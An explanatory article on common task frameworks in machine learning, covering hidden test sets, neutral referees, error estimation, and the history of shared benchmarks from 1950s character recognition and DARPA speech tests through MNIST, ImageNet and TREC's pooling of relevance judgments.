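# Common task frameworks: comparing machine-learning methods on shared data with hidden test sets

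## The parts of a common task framework

A common task framework is a way of comparing methods in machine learning, the field that builds computer programs by fitting them to examples. All competitors work on the same task with the same public training data. A neutral referee then scores their work on a hidden test set, a second set of data whose answers the competitors cannot see. The computational linguist Mark Liberman named the design, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, had adopted in the late 1980s. Contests on platforms such as Kaggle use this design, as did the Netflix Challenge, which paid $1 million to the team that best predicted customers' taste in films.

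A method here means a procedure for building a model, and a model is the single trained program produced by running that procedure on some data. People compare models hoping to learn about methods, and many of the problems with machine-learning contests arise from the difference between the two.

### Why authors make poor judges of their own methods

Researchers who propose a new method usually also design its test. They choose the datasets, the metric (the formula that turns a model's answers into a score) and the baselines (the simple or established methods the new one has to beat). Any of these choices can decide the result.

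*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper on a public collection of time series, uses a deliberately silly method to show how much the choice of datasets can affect a comparison. The method discards the first quarter of every series and compares the rest by Euclidean distance. It does poorly across the whole archive, but it beats Euclidean distance on the full series in all twenty datasets that the authors picked for their chart. An outsider who saw only those twenty could not tell whether the authors chose them before or after computing the results.

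Serious methods benefit just as easily from selective reporting. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024), Roque, Soares and colleagues ran thirteen forecasting methods on thirteen standard datasets and worked out what an author could claim by reporting results on only some of the datasets. With four datasets, a typical number for papers in the field, 46% of the methods could rank first and 77% could rank in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, but an author who chooses the six can still select ones that favor a particular method.

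A ranking can also depend on the choice of metric and how the scores are combined. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a published comparison of thirteen methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive. They recomputed the ranking under 288 combinations of defensible choices: which of the 18 datasets to include, which of two metrics to use, what to do when a method crashed, and how to average over datasets. Eight of the thirteen methods came first under at least one combination, and four more reached second place. The remaining method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, ignores the individual patient's characteristics, and its best rank was third. Ten of the thirteen also came last, or tied for last, under at least one combination.

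Only someone actively cheating would try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a more ordinary researcher, who adjusts one choice at a time and keeps whatever makes the favoured method look better. This brought eight of the thirteen methods to the best rank they could reach under any combination, and eleven needed no more than two adjustments.

Baselines are another part of the framework. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 76 papers that reported machine learning beating standard numerical solvers on the equations of fluid flow. In 60 of them the baseline was weak. Some papers timed the standard solver at a much higher accuracy than their own model reached, although the solver could have run far faster at equal accuracy. Others used a solver much slower than the best available for the problem.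 McGreivy and Hakim redid ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, and the standard solver did better in seven. The ten were mostly highly cited papers on simpler problems, so this result doesn't estimate the rate for the whole field, but it casts doubt on some of the papers that other researchers relied on most.

### The ingredients

A common task framework takes these choices out of the competitors' hands. Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), names three ingredients:

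1. A public training dataset, which gives a list of measurements and the correct label for each observation.
2. A set of enrolled competitors, who all have the task of inferring a prediction rule from those data.
3. A scoring referee, who runs each submitted rule on a sequestered test set and reports the score objectively and automatically.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) instead divide a predictive benchmark into four components: a learning problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The learning problem is to identify the digit in an image, and the metric is the share of images a model gets right. The best models now get about 99.87%, so researchers regard the benchmark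 as solved.

"Benchmark" is a broader term than "common task framework". It covers any task, dataset and metric that people use to compare methods, whoever does the scoring. A common task framework is a benchmark with a hidden test set and a neutral party in charge of it. MNIST is a benchmark but not a common task framework, because it has no neutral party and anyone can download its test images with the answers.

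This design makes it much harder to make a method look better than it is. The organiser sets the data and the metric before any competitor has a result to protect. Weak baselines are also less of a worry, because people who want a rival method to win can enter it themselves.

A common task framework cannot ensure that the organiser makes the right choices. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared forecasting methods on data from a marketplace for field technicians. They ranked the same nineteen methods from the same eight starting dates in two ways. The simple method that the company used came second when the methods forecast the market's total, but seventeenth when they forecast each customer separately. An honest organiser could have published either ranking. The framework still helps, because the organiser makes that choice instead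 of someone promoting a method.

### One submission from start to finish

Suppose an organiser wants to compare methods for sorting images into categories. The organiser publishes a large set of labelled images for training and keeps another 1,000, whose labels nobody else has. Two teams enter, one with method A and one with method B.

In *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) describe how a team competes in ctf4science, their framework for methods that predict physical systems. The team signs up, trains a model on the published data, submits files of predictions, and sees its score on the leaderboard.

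In the simplest arrangement, competitors receive the 1,000 test images without labels and send back 1,000 answers. In the other common arrangement, they send code for the referee to run, so they never see the images either. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2024), in *Competition platforms*, point out that running the code also lets organisers limit the computing power a submission uses and check that it follows the rules. Submitting code also makes the task harder, because competitors know less about what the test items look like.

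The referee compares the answers with the key. Method A's model has 900 right and method B's has 890, so the leaderboard lists A first with 90.0%, ahead of B with 89.0%.

The referee is often a company or a university group that runs a platform for many contests. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens counted 367 contests in 2023 that had more than $1,000 in prizes or a link to a conference, and third-party platforms hosted 317 of them. The organiser and the platform divide the work, which includes framing the problem, cleaning the data, scoring entries and publishing the results. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues, 2025) gives the role of referee to Sage Bionetworks, a non-profit research organisation. Under this plan, only Sage Bionetworks has access to the test set, and every team must also share the code behind its score.

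### Measured error and expected error

The leaderboard shows how two models did on 1,000 particular images. Researchers mainly want to know how the models would do on new images of the same kind, which statisticians treat as a separate quantity.

The measured error (Freiesleben and Zezulka call it the empirical error) is the average error on the test set. For a model $f$ and $m$ test items, each with an input $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$, it is

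$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

The symbol $\ell$ is the metric applied to a single item. In the example, it equals 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A's model made 100 mistakes on 1,000 items, so its measured error is 0.10. B's is 0.11.

The expected error is the average over unlimited new data:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell\big(f(X), Y\big)\big].$$

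Here $X$ and $Y$ are an input and its answer, drawn at random from the population the test items came from. Nobody can compute this number, because nobody has the whole population. The measured error can stand in for it under three conditions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka set out along with the ways each can be relaxed.

The test data must be independent of the model. If A's training data had included fifty of the 1,000 test images with their labels, the model could have memorized those answers, and its score of 900 would overstate its skill on new images. Weaker dependence is less harmful. For example, when a team uses its last score to choose its next submission, the test set slightly influences the model. The measured error may still be usable, but it becomes more uncertain, and a reliable estimate requires more test items.

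The test items must also be independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose the task is reading handwritten digits, and ten people each wrote a hundred of them. The test set has 1,000 items, but it largely tests how well a method reads those ten people's handwriting. A random sample from a fixed population is good enough for many purposes. For time series, where each value depends on earlier ones, statisticians use weaker assumptions, such as stationarity, which means that the statistical behaviour of the series stays the same over time.

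Finally, the test set must have enough items. If a model's expected error is 10%, its measured error on 1,000 independent items will be within about two percentage points of that in 19 out of 20 draws. The margin is about six points with 100 items and about 0.6 with 10,000. The number needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. A thousand items will easily separate a 10% error from a 20% error, but A and B are one point apart, so telling whether A is really better requires a statistical test.

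The referee keeps the answers hidden so that the test data stay independent of the models. Hiding the answers cannot make up for an organiser collecting too few items or taking them from the wrong source.

### With a referee and without one

On many benchmarks, researchers download the test set with its answers, score their own model and report the result in their paper. Kutz and colleagues call this self-reporting "a flawed premise" and support their criticism with a small experiment. They trained a neural network to fit a simple noisy curve, using data from one part of the curve, and tested it on a wider range. They did this 1,000 times, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. Every run fitted the training data about equally well, but the error on the test range varied from about 29 to 185, with an average of about 67.

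An author who holds the test answers can retrain the network until it gets a result near 29, then report that number. The result would be real but would badly misrepresent the method. This experiment is an extreme case because the network had to predict outside its training range, where neural networks are least dependable. But authors face the same temptation when the spread between training runs is half a percentage point and the gap between first and second place is even smaller.

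A withheld test set does not seem strictly necessary for comparing methods, though Kutz and colleagues conclude that it is. McGreivy and Hakim had no hidden test set, yet they corrected ten unfair comparisons by replacing each weak baseline with a stronger one. But such care is rare where nobody enforces it. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) and found that only 8 reran the competing models under one setup.

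Luck can still affect scores even with a referee. A team allowed many submissions can keep trying until one scores well by chance, and a team with only one submission may also have had a lucky run.

### A score belongs to a model

Team A's 900 correct answers came from one model, which the team trained by running its method on one set of training data from one random start. If the team had trained again on a fresh sample of images, the new model might have got 893 or 906 right.

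Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, give each question its own formula. The expected error $R(\hat{f}_n)$ describes one model $\hat{f}_n$, trained on $n$ examples. The error of the method $M$ that produced it is an average over all the models it might have produced:

$$R_n(M) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat{f}_n)\big],$$

where the average runs over random draws of the $n$ training examples and over whatever randomness the method itself uses. A hidden test set gives a direct estimate of $R(\hat{f}_n)$. A company that is about to put A's model into a product needs nothing more. A researcher who proposes method A is making a claim about $R_n(M)$, because the point of publishing a method is that other people will run it on other data.

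The second quantity, $R_n(M)$, is much harder to estimate. Luo and Barber prove that a black-box test, which only runs the method and examines its output, can establish little about $R_n(M)$ with statistical confidence unless the available data are many times larger than the training set. A reasonably large test set is enough to evaluate a single model.

Even a reliable estimate of $R_n(M)$ would measure team A's whole procedure, including how it cleaned the images and how long it trained, but the paper may credit a single idea. In the 40 reports that Türkoğlu examined, developers made 73 claims that some part of a model's design or training was new. The reports included a controlled comparison for 19 of these claims, testing models with and without the new part at the same size and on the same amount of the same data. Language models coded the reports for that study, and a script checked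 their quotations, so the counts may be off by a few. Still, for most of the claims, a reader could know precisely how well the finished model scored without knowing whether the new part had helped.

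## Origins in character and speech recognition

Machine-learning researchers shared test data for about 25 years before DARPA put a neutral party in charge of it. In the late 1950s, several American laboratories were developing ways for computers to read handwritten letters and digits. Each tested its method on its own samples, so nobody could tell which method was best. In 1959, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs designed a scanner so that they could test all the methods on the same characters.

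### Highleyman's characters

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, call the data from this scanner the first machine-learning benchmark. Fifty people each wrote out the 26 capital letters and the ten digits, 1,800 characters in all. The scanner turned each character into a 12-by-12 grid of black or white points, and Highleyman and Kamentsky stored the grids on punch cards.

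They soon found a result they could not reproduce. Woody Bledsoe and a colleague had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters. *AI as a Sport*, a history of benchmarking (Orr and Kang, 2024), reports that it recognised 19.6% on the new data. Bledsoe thought this figure was far too low and asked for the cards, which Highleyman mailed across the country to Sandia Labs.

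Bledsoe fitted his method to the characters of 40 writers and tested it on the other ten. Hardt and Recht think this may have been the first time anyone split a dataset into training and test parts. Because he divided the data by writer, the test measured how well the method could read the handwriting of new writers. After some tuning, he got about 40% of the characters right. This was half the accuracy he had first reported but twice what Highleyman and Kamentsky had found, so part of their shortfall probably came from how they had set up his method. Bledsoe blamed the small dataset and suggested that good performance might take 1,000 alphabets instead of 50.

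Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation then used the same split and did much better than Bledsoe. In 1963 Highleyman offered a copy of the data to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage. He called it an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard" and warned that a formal standard would need more thought and data.

Hardt and Recht estimate that fewer than twenty copies of Highleyman's data ever went out, but this may be too low. Nagy (2010) took part in the history of test data that he recounts in *Document Systems Analysis*. He describes a set of "50 alphabets" as the most often used ever, with over 50 requests by August 1967, and the description fits Highleyman's data.

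The most thorough experiments came in 1968 from John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Their simple baseline gave each new character the label of the most similar training character. Their best method detected edges in different parts of the image and used them to classify the character. They also informally tested how well people could read the characters.

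| Who or what read the characters | Error |
|---|---|
| Bledsoe's method, run by Highleyman and Kamentsky | 80.4% |
| Bledsoe's method, tuned by Bledsoe | about 60% |
| SRI's nearest-match baseline | 47.5% |
| Chow's method | 41.7% |
| SRI's best method | 31.7% |
| Human readers | 15.7% |

People misread about one character in six, so even a machine that read as well as a person would have seemed too unreliable to use. Munson, Duda and Hart concluded that the images were too coarse, and recommended a grid of at least 20 by 20 points and hundreds or even thousands of samples of each character.

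The test was also small, with only 360 characters from ten writers. That leaves a margin of error of at least five percentage points on an error rate near 32%, and probably more because each writer contributed 36 of the characters. The ten-point gap between SRI and Chow was probably real, but a gap of two or three points could easily have been chance.

Highleyman's data lacked two parts of a common task framework, since everyone who had the cards also had the answers and scored their own work. A committee of the engineers' association IEEE tried to make data sharing better organized. Nagy asked universities, companies and government agencies about it in 1967, and reported a consensus that reference data were "long overdue". The committee began advertising datasets in *Computer* magazine in January 1972 and had sold 60 by June 1973. Munson supplied one of the sets, which had 6,762 characters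 by 49 writers and cost $116.75 on magnetic tape. The minutes in Nagy's history mostly cover collecting, documenting and selling tapes, and don't describe anyone outside the laboratories scoring the results.

### Pierce's attack on speech recognition

The use of a referee to score methods on hidden test data came from speech recognition, where funders had stopped trusting researchers. Much of this distrust traces to John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Labs who had supervised the team that developed the transistor.

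In 1966 Pierce chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reported to the National Academy of Sciences on machine translation. The committee found the translations poor and recommended research on the science of language. It said that any money for translation should go to realistic, short-range goals. Liberman (2015), in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, says that funders inferred a harsher judgment than the report stated, and that US funding for machine translation went to zero for more than twenty years.

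Pierce was blunter about speech recognition in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." He also complained that a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that the work was "an experience, not an experiment", from which nobody learned anything definite.

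DARPA, then called ARPA, nevertheless paid for one large attempt. In 1971 it asked five groups to build demonstration systems for a simple speech task. *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* describes the outcome as a disappointment because HARPY, one of the systems, relied on brute force and failed with a larger vocabulary. The project got a reputation as a failure, and its funding ended in 1975. According to Liberman, there was no US research funding for speech recognition or machine translation from then until 1986.

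Some companies continued at their own expense. Frederick Jelinek joined IBM in 1972 and led its work on automatic dictation. According to Liberman's (2010) obituary, *Fred Jelinek*, the group kept the training and test data fixed, ran competing algorithms on them, and had a computer calculate the scores by a set formula. This answered Pierce's complaint that the work was not an experiment, because each comparison showed which algorithm did better. But IBM was still testing its own algorithms, so an outside funder would have had to take its word for the results.

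### Wayne's programme

In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, an official on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, found a way to make speech research fundable again, and in 1986 he started a new programme. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, then called the National Bureau of Standards, judged the results. One of its researchers, David Pallett, had argued in 1985 that tests using private speech recordings and poorly documented procedures gave little objective information.

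Liberman explains the design as a reply to both parts of Pierce's attack. NIST applied a fixed metric to shared data to guard against deceit. Participants also had to reveal their methods to DARPA and to one another when they presented their results, so that people would learn something, which a leaderboard alone would not have ensured.

Each project began with a detailed task definition and evaluation plan, which the organisers wrote in consultation with the researchers. NIST also wrote the scoring software and published it at the start. Participants received the training data and development test data straight away. The organisers held back a third set, the evaluation test data, for the periodic official tests.

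The best-known dataset from this period is TIMIT, named after Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It contains 6,300 utterances, ten from each of 630 speakers, or about five hours of speech. A prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988 and an improved version in October 1990. The participants were native speakers of American English, mostly employees of Texas Instruments. About 70% were men and 92% were White, so a good score on TIMIT was weak evidence of how well a system would recognize speech from other groups.

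TIMIT came divided into training and test data, but anyone with the disc could score themselves on the test data as often as they liked. An official round needed recordings that the participants had never heard. Wayne's 1991 programme note, *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, lists two other collections that DARPA was using for its speech recognition tests. One consisted of commands and queries read aloud, and the other of spontaneous questions about air travel.

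### How a round produced a score

A team entering a round with speech like TIMIT's would train a recogniser on the published recordings and their transcripts, then check it on the development data and adjust it. On the test date, the team would run the finished recogniser on the withheld recordings, and NIST's software would compare the output with the correct transcripts.

The usual metric for this comparison is the word error rate. The software lines up the two texts so that as few changes as possible turn one into the other, and counts three kinds of mistake: substitutions $S$, where the recogniser put a wrong word in place of the right one; deletions $D$, where it left a word out; and insertions $I$, where it added a word that nobody said. With $N$ words in the correct transcript, the rate is

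$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

One of the TIMIT sentences is "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year", which has 11 words. Suppose a recogniser returns "She had a dark suit in greasy water all the year". It has replaced "your" with "a", dropped "wash" and added "the". That makes three errors in 11 words, a word error rate of 27%. Because added words count as errors, a recogniser that produces many of them can score above 100%.

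The evaluation plan also has to state how to combine results from different sentences. If the same recogniser gets all five words of "This was easy for us" right, it has made three errors in 16 words, or 19%. Averaging the two sentences' rates, 27% and 0%, gives 14%. Either calculation is defensible, but participants need to know before they see any results which one the referee will use.

### From complaints to hourly tests

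Neither side liked the plan at first. People who agreed with Pierce said that no amount of measuring would turn water into gasoline. Researchers said it was like being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested over and over.

The official tests took place about twice a year, but the scoring software was public and ran automatically, so a laboratory could also score itself on data it already had. Liberman reports that the researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. They could try a small change and keep it if the error went down. These private tests did not use the evaluation data, so a team could run thousands of them and still be tested on new recordings on the test date.

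Groups also began to join without being paid. Wayne's 1991 note lists ten funded participants in the spoken-language programme, including MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Texas Instruments, and thanks AT&T for taking part voluntarily. The scores gave DARPA a record of gradual progress that could justify further funding before there was a product to show. DARPA extended the approach to machine translation and many other language problems, and to document search.

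Liberman also compares two conferences to show how much research practices changed. At a 1983 conference on applied language processing, none of the 34 presentations used a published dataset or a formal metric. At the main computational linguistics conference in 2010, all 274 used published data and published evaluation methods.

From three decades of such evaluations, Liberman draws a general pattern: error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year towards a limit that depends on the task and the quality of the data. He states this in words, but one way to write it is

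$$e_t = e_\infty + (e_0 - e_\infty)(1 - r)^t,$$

where $e_0$ is the error at the start, $e_\infty$ is the limit, and $r$ is the share of the remaining gap that researchers close each year. With a starting error of 40%, a limit of 10% and a yearly share of 20%, the error falls to 34% after one year, about 20% after five and about 13% after ten. The first year brings an improvement of six points and the tenth year less than one. Liberman says that most progress came from many small improvements, and that a gain of 1% was a reason to open the champagne.

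The limit of performance on a task is hard to know while work on it continues. Anyone could check the limit for Highleyman's characters, because people couldn't read them all either. But recognition of telephone conversations stalled at a word error rate of 20% to 30% around 2000, which could easily have been mistaken for the limit. In a 2015 talk, Liberman presented the same task as an example of continued progress.

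How much the framework contributed to this progress is uncertain. Liberman also credits faster computers, better statistical methods and the huge growth of digital text, but he thinks the change in research culture was probably more important. He is well placed to judge, but no comparison group of speech researchers had the same computers and data without a common task. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the success of benchmarks in general as "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson". The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that the tests brought the funding back. DARPA had given up on speech recognition in 1975, and it returned with a programme built around the tests.

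### Who invented it, and who named it

Published accounts give the credit to different people. Donoho says that Liberman called the design the "Common Task Framework", and cites Jelinek's obituary. But the phrase there is "common task method", in quotation marks, as if it were already in use. Liberman also used "method" in his 2015 talk, so "framework" may be Donoho's own word.

Liberman did not claim to have invented the design. The obituary credits Jelinek with defining and promoting the practice of comparing algorithms on shared data by criteria set in advance, and says that Wayne adopted the idea for DARPA. Orr and Kang credit Wayne with introducing the framework. These accounts are compatible if they refer to different contributions. Jelinek's group at IBM compared algorithms on fixed data with an automatic metric. Wayne turned this into a contest between laboratories, with withheld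 test data and a neutral referee. Liberman described it decades later and helped make it known outside speech research.

Common task frameworks began about twenty years before the Netflix Prize, which opened in October 2006. Kutz and colleagues are therefore wrong to suggest that the prize was "perhaps the earliest" one.

### UCI, MNIST and ImageNet

The rest of machine learning began sharing datasets at about the same time as speech research, but mostly without an independent evaluator to score methods on hidden test data. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. He was working on methods that classify a new case by its most similar known cases, and wanted to compare them with decision trees, which classify by a series of simple questions. He also thought it "ridiculous" that nobody had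 provided such a service. Other researchers quickly adopted the collection, the UCI Machine Learning Repository, because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones on the same data. By 1995 some were complaining that it encouraged dull papers about tiny improvements.

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, followed in 1998. Its 60,000 training images, about 6,000 per digit on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, provided what the SRI team had asked for thirty years earlier. The digits came from NIST, which had collected its training data from 2,000 Census Bureau employees and its test data from 500 high school students. A method could therefore have done badly on the NIST test data just because teenagers write differently from census workers. To avoid this, MNIST included digits from both groups in both its training and test sets.

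One of those creators, Yann LeCun, kept an informal leaderboard on his website. In February 1999 its error rates ranged from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for a version of LeNet, a neural network he had helped develop. The runners-up had 0.8%, a difference of about ten images out of the 10,000 in the test set. LeCun both kept the list and competed on it, which Wayne's design would not have allowed. Rival methods still took first place on MNIST for a while in the early 2000s.

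ImageNet was much larger. Its creators took category names from WordNet, a database of English words, searched the photo site Flickr for matching pictures, and paid people online to check them. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part over several years. By late 2011 the collection had some 32,000 categories.

The ImageNet challenge, an annual contest from 2010 to 2017, used only part of the ImageNet collection. For its best-known task, competitors received about 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 categories and had to label new images whose correct labels the organisers kept hidden. The categories are an odd selection, with 118 breeds of dog but only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). Hardt and Recht find no full explanation for this, but they note that researchers at the time were interested in distinguishing very similar categories.

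In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet contest with a deep neural network, which passes an image through many layers of simple computing units. The contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five best guesses. Their error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next-best team. By 2015 a much deeper network had won with an error rate of 3.6%. The 2012 result helped start the surge of neural-network research known as deep learning. It was hard to dismiss as a flattering comparison because the winners had not designed the test.

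## Earlier frameworks for document search, protein structure and forecasting

Organisers of a speech recognition contest can prepare the answers in advance by having people transcribe the recordings. Answers are harder to get in document search, protein structure and forecasting. Nobody can read half a million documents to check which ones a search engine should have found, working out the structure of a single protein can take a laboratory years, and a forecast can't be checked until later data arrive. Researchers in all three fields found ways to run contests anyway, but many of the weaknesses of those contests come from how the organisers got the answers.

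### The Cranfield experiments

Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, ran the best-known early tests of document search. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) describes a failed comparison that influenced Cleverdon. In the 1950s, two groups tested their rival library catalogues on 98 queries, and each group decided for itself which documents were relevant. Their decisions were quite different because they had interpreted the queries differently. Cleverdon concluded that one party should make all the relevance judgments, and he argued that groups should not evaluate their own systems.

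His first large experiment compared four ways of indexing 18,000 papers. Each of its 1,200 questions targeted one paper in the collection, and a search succeeded if it found that paper. This made scoring easy, but a search got no credit for finding a different paper that answered the question just as well.

For the second experiment, Cleverdon used only 1,400 documents and judged them far more thoroughly. He took about 200 recent papers and asked their authors to write down the question each paper addressed and to rate how relevant each of its references was to that question. His students then checked every document against every question, over 300,000 pairs, and asked the authors about any further documents that looked relevant.

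A test collection for document search consists of a set of documents, a set of questions or "topics", and a list of which documents are relevant to which topics. Anyone with a copy could score a new search engine without hiring judges. But according to Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*, many researchers were dissatisfied with such collections by 1990. Research groups used different data and different metrics, and companies that ran search systems doubted that results on so few documents would hold for their own much larger collections.

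### How TREC judges half a million documents

In 1991 DARPA asked NIST, which was already judging its speech contests, to build a much larger test collection. NIST also proposed an annual workshop, which began in 1992 as the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC).

Cleverdon's approach of judging every document against every topic was no longer feasible. The collection for the eighth TREC, in 1999, had about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, or 26 million document-topic pairs. At two judgments a minute, the rate Sanderson cites, one person would need about 27,000 working days. Judging a random sample would not help, because so few documents are relevant to any one topic that the sample might contain none.

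TREC's solution was pooling, which Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed in 1975. It works as follows:

1. NIST sends every team the documents and the topics.
2. Each team runs its search engine and submits a ranked list of documents for each topic.
3. NIST takes the top results, usually the first 100, from a selection of these lists and merges them into one pool per topic.
4. An assessor, usually the person who wrote the topic, reads every document in the pool and marks it relevant or not, without knowing which system found it.
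5. NIST scores all the lists. Any document outside the pool counts as not relevant.

In 1999 this reduced the work to 86,830 judgments, about 0.3% of the possible pairs. It also kept the answers secret, because the assessors made their judgments only after the teams had submitted their lists. Soboroff and Awad (2026) report in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* that most of NIST's assessors are retired intelligence analysts. Assessors often disagree about which documents are relevant, but the ranking of search methods changes little when a different person does the judging.

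The contests also gave the field a way to measure its progress. Scores from different years are not comparable, because each year had new topics. The team behind Cornell University's search engine SMART therefore kept a copy of the version it entered in each of the first eight years and ran every copy on every year's collection. Voorhees reports that the latest versions scored about twice as high as the earliest. This was only one system, but its results had tracked those of the other entrants each year.

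### A search engine outside the pool

NIST publishes the judgments after each round so that researchers can use them to test new search engines. Pooling can cause errors in these later tests. Suppose engines A and B took part in a round, and the judges read the top five results from each. Engine C comes out a year later, and its top five results include four relevant documents, two of which were not in the pool.

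| Search engine | Relevant documents in its top five | Of these, in the pool | Score from published judgments | Score if judges had read everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 4 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| C | 4 | 2 | 40% | 80% |

C is as good as B but ranks last on precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, because it found relevant documents that the other engines missed. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that an engine returns, is also distorted. If the pool contained only four of the six relevant documents, B, which returned those four, would appear to have found every relevant document.

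Early checks of the pools were reassuring. Donna Harman of NIST had assessors read the results ranked 101 to 200 in two early rounds, and they found 11% more relevant documents in one and 21% more in the other. The pools were incomplete, but that would make comparisons unfair only if it hurt some systems more than others.

Justin Zobel tested this in 1998 by taking each submission in turn, removing the relevant documents that only it had found, and scoring it again as if it had been outside the pool. Scores differed by 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most for the 1996 collection, and by 2.2% on average for the 1994 collection. The missing documents were spread fairly evenly across systems, so the rankings hardly changed.

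The first clear failure came from a collection of about a million news stories that TREC used in 2005. In *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) investigated an odd submission that Buckley himself had entered. Most search engines rank documents highly if they contain the words in a topic's title. Buckley's instead used 250 search terms per topic, taken from relevant documents in an older collection. It found 405 relevant documents that none of the other 49 pooled submissions had contributed. If it had been left out of the pool, its score on TREC's main metric would have fallen by nearly a quarter, from 0.266 to 0.202.

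The cause was the size of the collection. The judges read the top 55 results from each submission, and a million news stories contained enough documents with the title words to fill most of those places. Relevant documents that used other words rarely made it into the pool. The problem was probably worse in TREC's collections of 25 million web pages, where an average title word appeared in nearly nine out of ten documents judged relevant. Zobel's test can miss this kind of bias because it only compares systems that took part, and if they all favour title words, none will find the relevant documents missing from the pool.

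In 2010, Sanderson knew of no other submission that a pool would have disadvantaged so much, and could not say whether it was an isolated case or a sign of a wider problem. The question became more pressing with neural search engines, because older pools came from systems that mostly matched words. Neural engines compare the meanings of texts and can match a query about car repairs to a page about fixing automobiles.

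Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, simulated this situation with submissions from TREC 2019. They built pools from the top ten results of about half the traditional systems, then compared the resulting ranking of the neural systems with the official one. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. On the document task, tau was 0.68 for a metric that uses the whole top ten, but −0.12 for one that uses only the position of the first relevant result, so that ranking was almost unrelated to the official one. Pools built from half the neural systems did better, with 0.84 and 0.64 respectively. The traditional pools may have done worse partly because they were so small, since only 11 of the 38 submissions were traditional.

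In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) got the opposite result. They ran three neural systems on the 1999 collection, and NIST assessors read 3,842 documents that these and other systems had retrieved but the original judges had never seen. Only 158 were relevant, and adding them left the ranking of 134 submissions almost unchanged, with a tau above 0.99.

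The two results are compatible because the pools were so different. In 1999 the judges read over 1,700 documents per topic, and some submissions came from people who had searched by hand. Of the 4,728 relevant documents, 1,131 were found only by those people. When Voorhees and colleagues removed these documents and built new pools that included the neural systems but no manual searches, they recovered fewer than 100 of the 1,131. The loss hardly affected the ranking, with tau at 0.98 on one metric and above 0.99 on the other, and the three neural systems moved only modestly. The test was fairly undemanding, because two of those three did worse than a standard word-matching method. A stronger system might have found more of the missing documents, though Voorhees and colleagues think this would be unlikely to change its score much.

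Many popular collections have far fewer judgments. *BEIR* (2021), a set of search benchmarks, includes one on COVID-19 research from a TREC contest. It reports that only 6.4% of the top-ten results from BM25, a standard word-matching method, lacked a judgment there, and that the pool favoured systems of this type. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024) filled in the missing judgments for a collection of arguments, and scores rose most for engines that compare meanings. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) used a debate between AI agents to label passages that had no judgment. Across 25 search systems, an average of 17.1% of the top-ten results were relevant but unlabelled, and the share was higher for several of the more advanced systems.

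Pooling works even less well for systems that write an answer instead of listing documents. TREC's assessors now list the facts that a good answer should contain, then check which of them each answer covers and whether the documents it cites support them. Soboroff and Awad point out that these judgments aren't reusable, because a new system will almost never write the same answer as an old one, whereas a new search engine may return documents that assessors have already judged. Automatic judging could solve this, but it is still weak. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes a task in which teams submitted software to judge the relevance of passages, and reports that the best entries agreed with the human assessors only 30% to 34% of the time. TREC planned a separate track on automatic judging for 2026.

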